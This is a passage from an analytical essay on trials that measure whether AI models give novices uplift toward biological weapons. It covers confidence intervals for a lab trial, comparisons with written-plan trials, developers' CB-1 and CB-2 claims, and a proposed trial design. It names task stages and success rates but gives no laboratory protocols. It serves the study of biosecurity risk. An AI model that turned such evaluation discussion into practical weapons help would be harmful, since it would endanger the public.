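The difference on the core sequence is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error comes from the published counts:

**√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points**

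The 95% interval is therefore −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points. A formula better suited to so few successes gives roughly −10 to +7 points.

This result neither refutes nor establishes "no uplift", because the interval includes both zero and a gain of six percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

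The data support weaker safety claims better than stronger ones. If AI had added five points, a trial of this size would have shown a result less favorable to the safety claim than the one observed about 90% of the time, so "at most five points" passes with a severity of about 90%. For "no uplift at all", the severity is only about 60%. The severity can reach 90% even though the trial had a low chance of detecting an effect, because a five-point gain would usually have put the AI group ahead, though often by too little for statistical significance, and the AI group finished slightly behind. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a fivefold effect.

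Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If the unaided success rate is 6.6%, that is a gain of about two points, with a range from −2 to +9, so the true gain could be above or below the five-point limit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

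The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. If the study had run longer than eight weeks, this lead might have produced more completed tasks, or it might have disappeared at the hardest step, as in the earlier example where perfect help with the first stage of T added only half a point overall.

### Why the experts expected more

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The predicted gain of 15 points is well outside the interval, so they overestimated how much these models would help novices in this setting.

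Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The participants may also have used the models badly. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

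The trial is weaker evidence about future novices, who will have better models and more practice. The participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, although people had expected it to depend on tacit knowledge, skill that people usually learn by working beside someone. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work for an attack. The cell culture result partly supports their argument, but it also shows why uplift and danger are different. If many novices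 can do a task without AI, AI has less to add, even though the task is more dangerous than people thought.

### Smaller trials and digital tasks

Most other trials ask people to write something. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people without it on drafting plans for acquiring biological weapons, according to the table by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the laboratory trial, participants who could use Opus 4 finished the core sequence no more often than the internet group. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a large gain in written plans doesn't guarantee a large gain in completed laboratory work.

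The results of the written trials also differ. OpenAI's trial, with 100 participants, gave a ratio of 1.15, and a RAND trial with 15 teams gave 0.94. Neither result was statistically significant.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind, which used groups of eight to ten people. It seems to leave out earlier trials by OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's later trial of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.97 on a virology task, compared with 1.82 for Opus 4, and its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial".

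Vaccaro and colleagues list a digital trial in which Meta gave a cybersecurity challenge to 62 of its own volunteers and found no significant effect from using the model. Each person worked both with and without it. This design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison, but practice gained in the first round can be mistaken for uplift in the second. An old result like this is weak evidence about current models, which can do far more of the work themselves. Digital trials need no laboratory, so developers could repeat them much more often.

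### How developers word their claims now

Anthropic no longer makes the simple claim about novices for its strongest models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer "confidently rule out" uplift for people with basic scientific training. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones.

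Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution and doesn't mean anyone has measured uplift. The developer must then show that the safeguards work. The claim about novices depends on whether the released version withholds help, which testers check by attacking that version.

The CB-2 claim is about a different group of users. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 below the threshold on the grounds that the model can't replace scarce human experts, and a trial with novices couldn't test that claim. In the card's summary, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shares several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

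Such an argument is only as reliable as the earlier judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Small differences can also add up over several releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts a similar comparison for that model, provided its lower price and higher speed don't change the conclusion. They might, because a cheaper model gives an attacker more attempts for the same money.

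Anthropic says, while acknowledging uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 provides "limited" uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. A trial can refute this claim only if "limited", like "meaningful", is defined numerically first.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman found that the companies published high scores and concluded that the models were safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI didn't say why the model was still below the threshold or which result would have put it above. DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance.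 Stein-Perlman also thought the companies did too little to bring out the models' full abilities. DeepMind's score on one AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company let the model make several attempts.

One reader replied that high thresholds are defensible if benchmarks measure little of a model's real usefulness. The laboratory trial gives this some support, because its participants had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 without safety classifiers and showed little measurable gain. The companies' conclusions about novices may therefore have been roughly right. But the trial had not finished when the companies published their reports, so it can't make up for the explanations missing from them.

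Later reports explain more. The Opus 5.5 card's summary names the earlier model that Anthropic used for comparison and gives the type of weakness that decided the verdict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations, which makes it much easier to find the step that a critic rejects. However, the same report updates the threshold for novel weapons, which makes it harder to compare verdicts between reports.

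A longer argument can still fail to support its conclusion. In its original review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models that automate research and development in any field, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. That section was about automation, not help for novices, so the review is only indirect evidence on uplift claims. In September METR tested Opus 5.5 before release, focusing on AI research and development, and stated that it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Stein-Perlman's criticism applies less to the reasoning in recent reports than it did in 2025, but outsiders still need measured effects on people to check a claim about uplift.

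### A trial that would settle the claim about M

Suppose M's developer claims that M raises novices' scores on T by at most five points. The claim survives a trial if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies below five points and fails if the whole interval lies above. Otherwise, the trial is inconclusive. The table gives the group size needed for a 95% chance that the claim survives, under different assumptions.

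| Success without M | True uplift | Claimed limit | Novices per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5 points | About 490 |
| 5% | 2 points | 5 points | About 1,630 |
| 20% | None | 5 points | About 1,660 |
| 5% | None | 2 points | About 3,090 |

Even the trial in the first row would need more than six times as many people as the trial by Hong and colleagues. If M really added ten points, a trial of that size would refute the claim about three times in four. The developer should first measure the unaided success rate in a pilot, because it changes the numbers so much and Hong and colleagues expected nearly three times the rate they found.

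The comparison group should have the internet but no AI. If it had last year's model instead, small gains could accumulate unnoticed from one model to the next. The other group should use a version of M that doesn't refuse. If novices gain little from that version, they will almost certainly gain little from the released one. If they gain more than five points, the developer has to rely on safeguards and run a second trial on the released version. The model should stay the same throughout, unlike in Hong's study, where participants received new models partway through.

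Participants should have basic technical training, no experience with T, time to practise with M, and a reward for finishing. Experts from outside the company should choose the proxy task and make its third stage as hard as T's.

A cheaper trial of stage three alone might be enough. Anyone who finishes T has to pass that stage, so if fewer than 5% of novices with M can pass it, M can't add more than five points on the whole task. If the true pass rate is 2%, a trial with about 500 novices and no comparison group would probably show that it is below 5%. This doesn't work if M can show people a way around stage three, so experts would have to look for one first. If more than 5% pass, the uplift claim could still be true, but the developer would need the full trial to find out.
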